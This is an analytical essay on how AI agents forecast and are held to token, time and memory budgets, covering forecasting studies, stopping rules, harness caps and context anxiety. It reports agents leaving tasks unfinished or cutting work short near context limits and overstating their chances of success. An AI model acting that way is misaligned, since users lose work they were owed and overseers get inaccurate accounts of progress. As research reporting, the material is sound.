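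Human experts rated each task's difficulty by how long the repair would take a developer, and these ratings were also only weakly related to the number of tokens the agents used. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Token use also varied by chance. Over four attempts at the same task, the one that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest.

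*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method so that models could revise their forecasts as they worked, and compared them with a small statistical predictor trained on records of past runs. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 and the predictor were about equally accurate before a run started, with average errors of 152,000 and 144,000 tokens respectively. After some calls had completed, GPT-5.4's forecasts for the rest of the run were off by an average of 126,000 tokens, and the predictor's by 80,000.

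The models were also overconfident. Their ranges should have contained the true total 90% of the time, but did so 53% of the time before a run started and 77% after completed calls. The predictor's ranges, which were considerably wider, contained it 82% and 91% of the time. The predictor's advantage after completed calls is some of the best evidence for the judgement view, because it shows that the record of a run contains clues to the remaining cost that models fail to use.

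The predictor had an advantage, however, because it had learned from other runs on the same benchmarks. On kinds of task it had never seen, its error after completed calls was 1.47 times the model's. After training on 20 tasks of the new kind, its error fell to 0.85 times the model's. Much of the apparent good judgement here is knowledge of the resources similar tasks have used, which a model starting a fresh session usually lacks.

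### Too few tokens, too many minutes

Models tend to overestimate how long they will take, so simple optimism does not explain their errors. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three much newer models to predict how long they would take on 222 tasks, then timed them on separate runs. The forecasts were too high 83% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Claude Fable 5.1. All three had a median forecast of 15 minutes, while their actual median times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

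Models may overestimate how long their tasks take because they learn about durations from text about people. Garikaparthi noticed that models often predicted minutes, as one might for a person, for tasks that took them seconds. People don't spend tokens, so models have no similar human figure to copy when they forecast token use. Whatever the cause, an operator can't correct an agent's forecasts by assuming that they are always too optimistic.

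Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. All three agents could check a clock. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, and Fable in only 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable about twice as long. Most of this gap remained when the researchers ran each model in the other's harness, which suggests that the gap comes from the models and not from their instruments.

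Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of how long it was asked to take, so its poor timing does not mean that it misread the clock. On one hard question with a limit of 75 seconds, it thought for ten minutes before checking the time and answered after 15 minutes. Astra sometimes kept to time by finishing early and sleeping until the time was up. Its forecasts of how long a job would take were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9, so an agent can be good at following a clock and still be poor at predicting durations.

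### Doubt that does not track failure

When models do become less confident during a run, it may not be because they have detected a problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt 100 difficult coding tasks and asked a second agent, built on the same model, how likely the first was to succeed. When asked about the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but the true success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against a true 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%.

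Kaddour and colleagues also asked the agents to estimate their chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a run. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, ending below its true success rate, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. But the estimates fell by nearly the same amount on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed. The researchers also measured how often a successful run received a higher estimate than a failed one, where guessing would give 50%. GPT stayed at about 53%, Claude fell from 62% to 52%, and only Gemini improved, from 49% to 64%.

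This suggests a less flattering explanation for the late alarms in BAGEN. A model might answer "impossible" near the end of a run only because the run has been long, and long runs fail more often. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem with detecting failing runs by multiplying together an agent's stated confidence at each step. On one set of household tasks, the method generally worked just as well when the researchers replaced the stated confidences with numbers that carried no information about confidence. The product shrinks with every step, so it mostly measured the length of the run.

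### What training changed

If the main problem is poor judgement, training should improve it without any new instrument. Lin and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a simpler version of Sokoban. They first trained it on 794 examples with correct answers, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training favours those that score well.

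Before training, the model was right only 25.5% of the time about whether a run could still succeed, although guessing would have given 50%. Training on examples alone raised this to about 90%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and needed only to learn how to express it. Accuracy below chance does suggest trouble with the form of the answer. But the training puzzles were all small and had the same 2,500-token limit, so the model could instead have learned a rule of thumb for recognizing failing runs under that limit.

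The ranges improved less. The untrained model's ranges contained the true cost 10.5% of the time. After both stages of training, the best-balanced version reached 47%, and the middle of its range was typically off by 28%. A model trained to set its ranges by adding and subtracting 1,000 tokens covered the true cost about 90% of the time or more, but only with ranges too wide to be of much use. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed, and the model learned to answer "impossible" every time.

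Results in other environments varied widely. After training, the same model's ranges contained the true cost 57% of the time on Search-R1 and 79% of the time for spending in Warehouse. On SWE-bench, the closest of the four to an ordinary coding job, none of its ranges contained the true cost, and nearly half of its answers were not in a valid format.

The training also transferred poorly. Small models trained on Sokoban and tested on Search-R1, or the reverse, scored only 17 to 36% of what they had on the task they trained on. This counts against the idea that training released a general ability. It fits better with TokenCast's finding that forecasting depends on experience with similar work, so a developer would probably have to train an agent on the kinds of job it will do.

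### Stopping early

Even poor forecasts can save tokens if the agent acts on them. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of ending each recorded run the first time the model answered "impossible". This would have saved from 28% (Opus) to 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens spent on failed runs. The overall success rate would have dropped by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the runs stopped early would otherwise have succeeded.

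Those averages combine very different environments. On SWE-bench, no model gave a false alarm at any point tested, and stopping saved between 7 and 51% of the tokens. On Search-R1, most runs were too short for stopping to save much. On Warehouse, GPT-5.2 would have saved 91%, but it gave 176 false alarms. Lin and colleagues report a rate of 13.8%, which divides by all 1,279 stopping points. Only half of the runs were feasible, so the rate on those runs was about 27%. Each run had ten stopping points, so the false alarms must have come from at least 18 of the 64 feasible runs, and the policy would have ended those runs.

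The trade is worth making if it lowers the cost per solved task. Suppose 100 runs each cost the same and 60 succeed. If a stopping rule wrongly ends three of the successes, it has to save more than 12.5% of the cost of the 40 failures to lower the cost per solved task. If it saves half the cost of the failures, the cost per solved task falls by about 16%. Neither these figures nor Lin and colleagues' savings include the cost of asking for forecasts, and a model that rereads a long transcript at every turn to judge its prospects could use up much of what it saves.

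Using a small, specially trained model as the judge can reduce that cost. *StopLoss* (2026) describes one trained to recognise coding runs that are going to fail. It caught more failing runs than general-purpose models did on the same 213 runs, and monitoring them all cost $0.15, compared with $2.03 to $15.36 for the general-purpose models. This supports the idea that training can improve judgement, although the trained model was separate from the agent doing the work.

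*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes agents that persist after the evidence shows they need outside help from agents that hand a task back before investigating it properly. Making agents more pessimistic would reduce the first error but increase the second, as would context anxiety. Agents need to tell the two situations apart, and they mostly could not in the mid-run estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected.

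### Whether richer readings would help

Supporters of better instruments can reply that a running total shows an agent how much it has used but not how much progress it has made, so a model that forecasts badly from a total might do better with more information.

TokenCast offers some support for this. After a call has finished, three of the most useful inputs to its predictor are the size of the last prompt, the number of items left on the agent's plan and the number of recent calls that made no progress. Ouyang and colleagues also compared two ways of describing a stretch of work to the predictor. One used only token totals and the lengths of inputs and outputs, while the other used the number of calls, the growth in context and the remaining cost. On a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the median of past runs, forecasts for whole tasks had an error of 0.88 with the first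 description and 0.71 with the second. A harness could calculate most of these quantities and put them in the agent's prompt. However, the predictor had learned how to weigh them from thousands of runs, and a model reading the same list would have to work that out for itself.

A count of how often an agent has opened or edited each file might be another useful reading. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, agents reopened and re-edited the same files much more in the more expensive attempts at a task, with little gain in accuracy. Information about earlier jobs also helps. The prompt in that study included one worked example of a cost estimate, and without it Sonnet 4.5's correlations fell from as high as 0.39 to below 0.14. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), researchers predicted the cost of new coding tasks with a cheap preliminary probe, which a harness could also run before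 work begins.

More information does not always improve judgement. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, agents that saw the finished repair were no better at telling success from failure than agents that saw only the task and the original code. In one case, an agent asked beforehand gave a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk. An agent shown the finished repair found it plausible and gave 82%, but the repair failed. Asking agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate made them less overconfident without giving them any new data. None of them could run the project's tests, which would have provided far better evidence than another look at the code.

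Extra self-assessment can also interfere with an agent's task. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, average task success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as the researchers required agents to report their uncertainty in more detail.

A sound judgement is useful only if the agent acts on it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that rated their own search results as useless and then kept searching. The researchers, working mainly with small models, told the agents how many steps they had, what each call cost and even which stopping rule to follow. This information changed when the agents stopped, but their stopping still did not reliably follow their ratings. Every model did better when the harness enforced the rule than when the model was only told to follow it.

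## The view that limits must be enforced outside the agent

A limit that the harness enforces holds whatever the agent believes about its own state. If an agent has repeated the same step for a week but is sure it has nearly finished, a spending cap will still end the run. Unlike a rule that ends the run when the agent forecasts failure, a cap doesn't depend on the forecast being good. It also lets the operator know in advance roughly how much a run can cost.

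*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) reports second hand that in late 2025, two agents in a team of four got stuck in a loop of asking for clarification for eleven days. The engineers had set no budget or stopping condition and were not tracking the cost, so they found out only when they received a bill for $47,000. Smaller cases are well documented. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 projects. In one, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because a fault made the program compact its context repeatedly. The collection can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched for reports of them.

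### Limits stated only in the prompt

Models often exceed tight limits that appear only in the prompt. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o-mini an arithmetic problem to solve step by step. It used 258 tokens with no limit, 86 when told to use fewer than 50, and 157 when told to use fewer than 10. Han and colleagues call this increase under a tighter limit token elasticity, and they think the model ignores a limit it can't meet and goes back to reasoning at length.

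GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but makers of current models still don't treat a stated budget as binding. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that newer Claude models receive as they work, and calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap". A model may exceed the budget to finish an action if interrupting it would be more disruptive than finishing it.

### What a contract specifies

Ye and Tan's answer, published in January 2026, is to attach a formal contract to each agent and have software outside the agent enforce it. A contract has seven parts:

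| Part | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Input (I) | What the agent receives, such as a repository and the number of a proposed change |
| Output (O) | What it must deliver and the minimum quality, such as finding 80% of the issues |
| Skills (S) | The tools and abilities it may use |
| Resources (R) | A separate budget for each resource, such as 100,000 tokens, 50 API calls and $5 |
| Time (T) | A start time and a maximum duration |
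| Success criteria (Φ) | Conditions with weights, and the total weight that counts as success |
| Termination (Ψ) | Events that end the contract regardless of success, such as an exhausted budget or a cancellation |

If passing the tests has a weight of 0.7, human review has a weight of 0.3, and the threshold for success is 0.7, an agent can succeed without the review but not without passing the tests.

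An active contract ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated (a resource ran out), expired (time ran out) or terminated (someone cancelled it). The rules leave a small gap, because an agent that meets its goal with its last token satisfies the conditions for both "fulfilled" and "violated".

A monitor calculates what fraction of each budget the agent has used as it works, and reports the highest. If the agent has used 30% of its tokens, half its time and 90% of its web searches, the monitor reports 90%. Ye and Tan enforce the contract in two ways. Soft enforcement puts the remaining budget in the prompt so that the agent can adjust. Hard enforcement halts the agent when any budget runs out, whether or not it has adjusted.

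Even hard enforcement can act too late. Ye and Tan's monitor receives a model call's token count only after the call has finished, so it can prevent the next call but can't interrupt one that is using too many tokens.

### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

When a parent agent hands work to sub-agents, the budgets it gives them must not add up to more than its own. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law. The parent can divide the budget equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each part of the work, or according to what the sub-agents request. In each case it first sets aside a reserve, typically 10 to 15%.

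Suppose a parent agent has 100,000 tokens left after planning a job and divides the work among three sub-agents. Each will return a 2,000-token report, and the final answer will take 3,000 tokens to write, so the parent needs 9,000 tokens to read the reports and answer. If it gives each sub-agent 33,333 tokens and they use them all, it has one token left and can do neither. With a 15% reserve, each sub-agent gets (100,000 − 15,000)/3 = 28,333 tokens, and the parent keeps 15,000, which is 6,000 more than it needs.

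The parent may need those 6,000 tokens, because each sub-agent can exceed its share during its last call. If each goes over by 2,000, the parent has just enough left for the answer. If each goes over by 4,000, the sub-agents use 97,000 tokens and the remaining 3,000 are too few. The reserve therefore has to cover the final step plus the likely overshoot of every sub-agent.

Ye and Tan also let sub-agents return unused tokens. If a sub-agent finishes after using 20,000 tokens, its remaining 8,333 join the reserve, making 23,333 available for reallocation. Their formula treats all these tokens alike, so a harness that followed it literally could reallocate the tokens needed for the final answer.

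The alternative is one shared budget, which can be overspent when sub-agents run at the same time. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared budget of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a US cent) and one call each, at 23 units per call. All three checked the balance before any of them had recorded its spending, so together they spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials, but Khan had set the model's randomness to zero, so the trials were close to one trial repeated.

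The overspending stopped when each sub-agent had to reserve an estimated 31 units before its call, with a lock so that only one could reserve at a time. But only the first sub-agent could proceed, although the budget would have covered two calls. Dividing the 60 units equally among the three sub-agents gave each 20, less than the estimate of 31, so none could start. With a budget of 100 units, each share was 33 and all three finished.

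### Testing the contracts

Ye and Tan ran four experiments with two small Gemini models. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems, and another tested it and asked for revisions. With a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds and six model calls, and prompts that showed what remained. Without a contract, they had no token limit and up to six rounds.

| | Without contract | With contract |
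|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved (of 70) | 42 | 37 |

Token use fell by 90%, and its variance fell by a factor of 525. The difference of five solved problems could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but the experiment is too small to rule out a real loss.

The token cap can't have caused the saving, because the variance is so low that no contracted run can have used more than about 30,000 tokens, well below the cap of 50,000. The tighter limits on rounds and calls must account for part of the saving, but the number of calls only halved, while the average number of tokens per call fell by 80%. Either the prompts made the agents briefer, or the runs without a contract used most of their tokens in long, late rounds that the contract would have prevented. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of hard and soft enforcement.

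In the second experiment, a researcher, an analyst and a report writer shared 100,000 tokens on each of 50 topics. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation law. This is a modest result, because the law concerns the budgets that the parent hands out, and software can check their sum before any agent starts. Actual token use is harder to control. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. Reports written under contracts also varied much less in quality than those written without them, but mostly because one run without a contract failed badly.

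The third experiment used 24 exercises in writing crisis messages. Agents with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds used 23% fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without limits kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it, while its counterpart with limits finished. The fourth experiment varied the time limit on logic puzzles, and it illustrates the drawback of a cap better than the benefit.

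### Spending and time caps in use

Operators can already set caps at several levels. Anthropic's *agent loop* describes those in the Agent SDK, its toolkit for building agents, and *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) covers those for Anthropic's hosted agents. Docker's *Budget* and OpenAI's *Spend limits* describe two more.

| Cap | What it covers | At the limit | Possible overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit on a request to Claude | one response | the response breaks off | none |
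| Dollar cap in the Agent SDK | a session and its sub-agents | the run ends with an error naming the limit | one response, plus what running sub-agents spend before they stop |
| Budget on a hosted Claude session | a session and its sub-agents | the session pauses | one request |
| Docker budget for money, tokens or time | a session and its sub-agents | the run ends | one turn |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | a project or organisation, for a month | the API refuses requests | a small amount while the limit takes effect |

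OpenAI also offers spend alerts, but these only notify people and don't stop the traffic. Khan recommends using a provider's cap as the overall limit, because no fault in the operator's own code can bypass it, and setting separate limits for individual agents within it.

Most of these caps can overshoot because they compare spending with the limit after a response arrives. A harness can avoid this by estimating the most a call could cost, reserving that amount, and refusing the call if the remaining budget can't cover it. Khan compared this method with five existing set-ups on a task that made agents retry in a loop under a two-cent cap. Two counted spending after each call, and the other three limited only the number of steps or turns. All five overspent in every run, while Khan's software never did. A four-line counter that used the same estimates did equally well with a single agent.

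The drawback is that a safe estimate is usually too high. In one trial with a five-cent cap, Khan's software completed 22 of 40 small tasks and refused the other 18 after spending 4.04 cents. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more. The method also works poorly for models whose hidden reasoning tokens are billed, because the request may not limit how many of those tokens the model produces.

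Time caps have the same weakness as caps that count money after each call. Docker checks elapsed time only between turns and does not interrupt a model call or tool already running. Such a cap would not have cut short Claude Fable 5.1's ten minutes of thinking on the 75-second question. Docker counts only the time agents spend working, so that a session left open during a coffee break doesn't use up its allowance.

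The context window is a hard limit that no operator has to set. With newer Claude models, Anthropic's API accepts a request even if the input and the maximum output together would exceed the window. If the response then fills the window, it stops, and the API returns a full context window as the reason. With older models, the API by default returns an error before the model writes anything. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code gets this error, it retries with a smaller output limit, or compacts the session if that can't work.

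These caps all depend on correct figures, just as an agent does. Docker's dollar cap does not cover models for which it has no price, although it displays a warning. With an external limit, the agent doesn't have to judge its own state, but the operator still needs accurate figures.

### Limits on memory and processor use

The programs that an agent starts can exhaust a machine while the agent's token use looks normal. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured memory use in 144 runs of Claude Code on software repairs, 111 with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Code itself needed a steady 185 megabytes or so. Running tests or installing packages raised memory use to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, with peaks of up to 4 gigabytes in some tasks, typically for one or two seconds. In the most extreme run, a repair to a medical imaging library,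 memory use peaked at 4,060 megabytes, 15.4 times its average of 264.

An agent would have trouble predicting these bursts. Peak memory depended on which commands the agent ran and was almost unrelated to the length of the conversation. With Haiku, 98.5% of the large bursts came during tool calls. The model can't react while it waits for a result, and the burst is usually over by the time it reads a memory gauge.

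Linux can enforce limits on a group of processes through a feature called control groups, or cgroups. When the group exceeds a soft memory limit, the kernel (the core of the operating system) slows the processes and tries to reclaim memory. If the group reaches a hard limit and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel kills a process. A processor limit only slows the group, and it mattered less here because the agents used less than 14% of one core on average.

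The memory limit is hard to set. In the medical imaging run, a hard limit near the average would have killed the tests, while a limit at the peak would have left about 93% of the memory idle on average. At 2 to 4 gigabytes per agent, a machine with 128 gigabytes has room for only 32 to 64 agents.

Zheng and colleagues' solution gives every tool call its own cgroup, so the harness can slow down or freeze a test run without touching the agent that started it. They tested the kernel part without live agents, by replaying three recorded memory traces that together needed about 1,233 megabytes on a machine limited to 1,100. With no protection, the kernel killed one of the three processes. When protection was on, all three finished, though the two low-priority processes slowed down and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer.

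### Work lost at the limit

The most obvious objection to caps is that they can end work that was going well. Ye and Tan gave agents logic puzzles with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, 60 seconds and a little reasoning, or 90 seconds and more reasoning. Success rose from 70% to 76% to 86%, while timeouts fell from 26% of runs to 14% to 10%. Timeouts probably counted as failures, in which case they made up 13 of the 15 failures at the shortest setting. Token caps have a similar effect. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), limits of between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens lowered the accuracy of six models on maths problems, and models that normally reasoned at length tended to lose the most accuracy.

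Defenders reply that a cap doesn't have to destroy the agent's work. Avilla set a ten-cent cap on an agent that was researching a market report. The session paused at 12 cents, after 11 tool calls and before the agent had written a word. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued from the same point and finished at $1.83. Someone still had to decide that the report was worth more money. Docker's budget stop, by contrast, offers no option to continue, on the grounds that an operator who sets a ceiling intends it to be final.

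Saved checkpoints serve the same purpose when the agent is stopped more abruptly. Some harnesses save the conversation as they go. Anthropic's Agent SDK, for example, writes it to disk and can restore it in a later session. Zheng and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about such harnesses when they argue that killing an agent's container (the isolated environment it runs in) destroys minutes of accumulated context that nobody can restore. Killing the container does still destroy a half-finished test run and any file that existed only inside it.

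A third reply is to warn the agent before the hard limit, so that it can finish in time. Ye and Tan suggest a warning at 80% of any budget. This works only if the warning and the cap count the same thing. Anthropic's task budget counts each piece of text once, however often the harness resends it. In the company's worked example, three requests use 19,000 tokens of the budget. A Docker budget, which counts all input and output, would record about 35,800 for the same requests, made up of about 20,800 tokens of input and 15,000 of output. With a limit of 30,000 on both, the agent would see 11,000 tokens remaining when the harness stopped it.

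### Finding out why a run stopped

A cap also reveals little about why the budget ran out. An agent that spent $5 on a hard problem and one that spent $5 repeating a failed command stop with the same message. Docker's message gives the exact setting and the amounts, and OpenAI's error code distinguishes a project's limit from an organisation's, but neither gives the cause. Even people with a written account of an incident find the cause hard to identify. When two raters sorted Khan's cases into eight causes, their agreement was 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

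Defenders can fairly answer that a cap is meant to contain the damage while someone investigates. Separate limits also make the cause a little easier to find. If an agent runs out of web searches with most of its tokens unused, the operator knows to check the searches first.

The more dangerous problem is that an agent may not know a limit stopped something, and may misread the result. If the kernel kills a test run for using too much memory, the agent may conclude that working code is wrong and start changing it. If a harness reports a halted sub-agent as finished, with an empty result, the parent may assume there was nothing to find. A limit can also cut off a response in the middle of a tool call. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers to retry such a request with a higher limit, and to add a notice to any truncated text saying that it is incomplete.

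The remedy is an explicit stop reason. Anthropic's API distinguishes a response that ended naturally from one that reached its output limit or filled the context window. Strands Agents, another toolkit for building agents, also has separate stop reasons for running out of turns and running out of total tokens. But these labels go to the harness, and developers can easily check the wrong one. When the Agent SDK ends a run for exceeding its budget, it reports the error in one field, while the field called "stop reason" still holds the value from the model's last response, which may indicate only that the model requested a tool.

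The harness also has to tell the model why a tool call failed. When the kernel kills a call in Zheng and colleagues' design, the error output includes a plain-language note that gives the peak memory and suggests trying something smaller. An agent could then run one test file instead of the whole suite. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested whether agents follow the advice.

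## Does showing an agent its remaining budget help it?

A harness that tells an agent why a limit stopped something could also show the agent beforehand how much of the limit is left. People who want better instruments would always show this figure. People who blame poor judgement expect a model to misread it or overreact to it. People who rely on outside limits think the figure matters little, because the harness will compact the context or stop the run anyway. The experimental evidence so far mostly supports showing the figure, but two companies that build agents have found reasons to disguise it or leave it out.

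### Anthropic's running count

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 receive a running token count, a feature Anthropic calls context awareness. The API, the service through which developers send requests to a model, automatically adds the total and each update to the prompt. The count includes images.

In June 2026, Anthropic still said that it trained these models to use the count precisely and to keep working until the very end. It compared a model without the count to a contestant on a cooking show with no clock. By late November it had dropped both statements, and it now claims only that the count saves a model from guessing how much space is left. It had also removed Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the list of models with the feature, without giving a reason. Because Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms, Haiku 4.5 is the only model there that still receives the count.

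### Context anxiety in Devin

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) is an early account of how a model that estimates its remaining context behaves in practice. Cognition makes Devin, a coding agent, and had to rework it when Sonnet 4.5 came out that September. When the model estimated that it was near the end of its context window, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room left. An instruction at the start of the prompt did not stop this, so Cognition repeated it at the end. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though it stated its estimates very precisely.

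Some of the model's other habits were useful. It paced itself by running more tool calls in parallel early in the context window and becoming more cautious near the limit. It also wrote more notes for itself as the window filled, but these left out important details, and performance dropped when they replaced Cognition's own summaries. The model sometimes used more tokens writing notes than solving the problem.

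The fix that worked well for Cognition was to enable a version of the model with a million-token window but cap actual use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved as if it had plenty of space and stopped cutting work short. If it was using Anthropic's count, that count would have shown 850,000 tokens remaining after the first 150,000, instead of 50,000. Even at the cap, it would have shown 800,000.

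The trick therefore worked by misstating how many tokens the agent had left before the limit that mattered. The agent has no information about the 200,000-token cap and can't pace its work to fit, so the harness has to compact the session before it reaches the cap. Anthropic also offered the larger window only to some organisations, as a beta feature, and charged more for requests above 200,000 tokens, which the cap avoided.

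Cognition does not report the size of the model's errors, how often it stopped early or, most importantly, what count it was receiving. If Anthropic's count was in the prompt, the model had the correct figure and failed to use it. An out-of-date count would not explain why the model underestimated its remaining space, because that space shrinks between updates and an old figure would be too high. The exception is a figure from just before a compaction, which frees space. If there was no count in the prompt, the model was guessing, and the precision of its guesses did not make them more reliable. The models that Shao and colleagues tested also gave specific wrong numbers when they had no count.

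The trick worked even though it left the usable space unchanged, so the model was probably reacting to something it was told about the window. The stated total is the obvious candidate, since Anthropic set it at 200,000, 500,000 or a million tokens depending on the customer's access.

### From resets to hiding the count

Anthropic described the same problem in October 2025, when it warned developers that Claude might try to wrap up as it neared its context limit. For harnesses that compact the context automatically, Anthropic suggested telling Claude about the compaction and instructing it to save its progress and not stop early.

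Compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's own long coding runs, so Anthropic used context resets. In a reset, the harness clears the context window completely and starts a new agent with a written handover. Resets add delay and use extra tokens, and they work only if the handover contains everything the next agent needs.

Compaction didn't solve the problem, even though it frees most of the window. An agent that reacted only to the remaining space should have gone back to working normally, so perhaps Sonnet 4.5 also reacted to signs that the session had been long, such as the summary at the top of its context.

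Anthropic found that the behaviour had largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and it dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* puts it more strongly, calling the behaviour "gone" and the resets "dead weight". Anthropic presents this as an example of models improving until they no longer need part of a harness.

However, Sonnet 4.5 received the automatic count and, according to Anthropic's documentation, Opus 4.5 did not. Opus may have stopped quitting early because it was better at handling a nearly full context window, or because it had no countdown to prompt it. Running Sonnet 4.5 without the count would have helped to separate these explanations.

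The problem returned in a milder form in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, in very long sessions the model can occasionally suggest a new session, offer to summarise and hand over, or trim its own work. This happens most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens, so Anthropic advises developers to avoid showing such counts where possible. If the harness must show one, Anthropic suggests reassuring the model that it has ample context and shouldn't stop because of context limits.

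The reassurance is a fixed sentence, so it could appear next to a reading of 5,000 tokens remaining. That does little harm if the harness is about to compact the session, but otherwise the reassurance is false. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still includes the older advice, which is better in this respect because it explains that a low reading will lead to compaction and tells the model to save its work first.

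Agents can also stop early for reasons other than a countdown. Anthropic notes that, late in a long session, Fable 5 sometimes describes its next step but ends its turn without taking it. For the next model, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* offers a general instruction against stopping early, which includes not stopping because the context or session is long.

It is unclear how far the advice about countdowns applies to Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic lists finishing long tasks among the ways Fable 5.2 differs from earlier models. It also tells developers to assume that a technique naming one model was measured on that model, and to test it before using it on another. None of this advice includes figures for how often agents stop early with and without a countdown, so it carries only the weight of experienced practitioners' observations.

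### Budgets that end the job

Anthropic also offers developers a countdown, which seems inconsistent with its advice to hide one. Developers can turn on this feature, called task budgets, for Fable 5, Fable 5.2 and other models. The countdown updates as the model reasons and writes, and after tool results. Anthropic says the model uses it to set priorities and finish gracefully, for instance by reporting its findings before the budget runs out.

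The two policies make sense together because the limits mean different things. A full context window doesn't have to end a job if the harness can compact it, so an agent that stops when the window fills has usually made a mistake. A task budget is the amount the developer wants to spend, so an agent that wraps up as the budget runs out is doing what the developer asked.

The same reasoning applies when a harness will stop the agent at the limit. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown* describes a harness that starts each user message with the tokens, dollars and steps remaining. Without this warning, the agent may begin another file just before the harness ends the run, and lose the unfinished work.

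The countdown has to be right, however, and it can read too low in at least two ways. One occurs when a new message from the user starts a fresh budget. Anthropic notes that the countdown still includes earlier turns while their text remains in the context. If the first job used 60,000 tokens and a follow-up question has a budget of 100,000, the agent would start with a reading of about 40,000.

The second error comes from the developer's own code. A developer who summarises the history can tell the API how much of the budget remains, because the API can no longer count the deleted text. If the code does this on every request and also resends the full history, the API subtracts the same tokens twice. With a budget of T and true spending of s, the agent sees

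reading = T − 2s

An agent that has used 30,000 of its 100,000 tokens would see 40,000 remaining instead of 70,000, and the count would reach zero with half the budget unspent. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that this undercount makes Claude wrap up early. From outside, the early stopping looks just like context anxiety, so a developer whose agent keeps quitting should check the count before blaming the model.

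An accurate budget can also be too small. Anthropic says Claude may decline a task, shrink it drastically or stop with a partial result if it gets 20,000 tokens for a coding job of several hours. This is a fairly reasonable response to a budget too small for the job. Anthropic recommends measuring how many tokens typical tasks use with no budget, then starting from the 99th percentile, the amount that only one task in a hundred exceeds. A budget that large would mainly restrain the few tasks that use far more tokens than usual.

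### Why displays helped in experiments

VISTA's dashboard and the Budget Tracker both improved results, so a visible budget doesn't always hurt. One possible explanation is that both gave the agent a useful way to respond. VISTA's agent could archive a block when space ran short, and the Budget Tracker came with advice on how to search at each budget level. A bare countdown shows that the budget is running out but gives the agent no way to respond except to do less or stop.

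One of Anthropic's suggestions for Fable 5.1 also pairs a number with instructions on what to do about it. At its highest effort settings, the model may draft a long document in its reasoning and then write it out again as its answer, using up the output limit. Anthropic advises developers to state the actual limit, explain that exceeding it will cut off the reply, and tell the model to use its reasoning for planning and difficult decisions instead. Anthropic reports that this makes the reasoning much shorter on prose and code requests, but the instructions might have had the same effect without the number.

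This explanation is an interpretation, and Devin doesn't fit it well. Besides stopping, Sonnet 4.5 could write notes to files, and it did so more as the window filled, but it still quit early. Perhaps notes weren't enough because writing them uses space in the window, while archiving frees it.

The difference may also come from the models, since the main VISTA runs used Gemini 3 Flash and the reports of context anxiety concern Claude models. Another possible explanation is that the agents in the experiments faced real limits, whereas those in the reports often had context to spare or a harness that would free some up.

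An experiment could separate the effect of seeing a countdown from the effect of being able to free space by archiving. It would run the same model on the same long tasks under four conditions: neither feature, only the countdown, only archiving, and both. Xu and colleagues have results for something close to three of these, but not for the countdown alone.

If the interpretation is right, a countdown should make an agent that can't archive stop earlier and solve fewer tasks, but should help an agent that can. If the countdown helps both, the interpretation is wrong. The experiment should include at least one Claude and one Gemini model, and record how much space each agent had left when it stopped. It could also give some agents a false total of a million tokens, as Cognition did. If those agents still quit early, they are probably reacting to the length of the session rather than the number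 they were shown.

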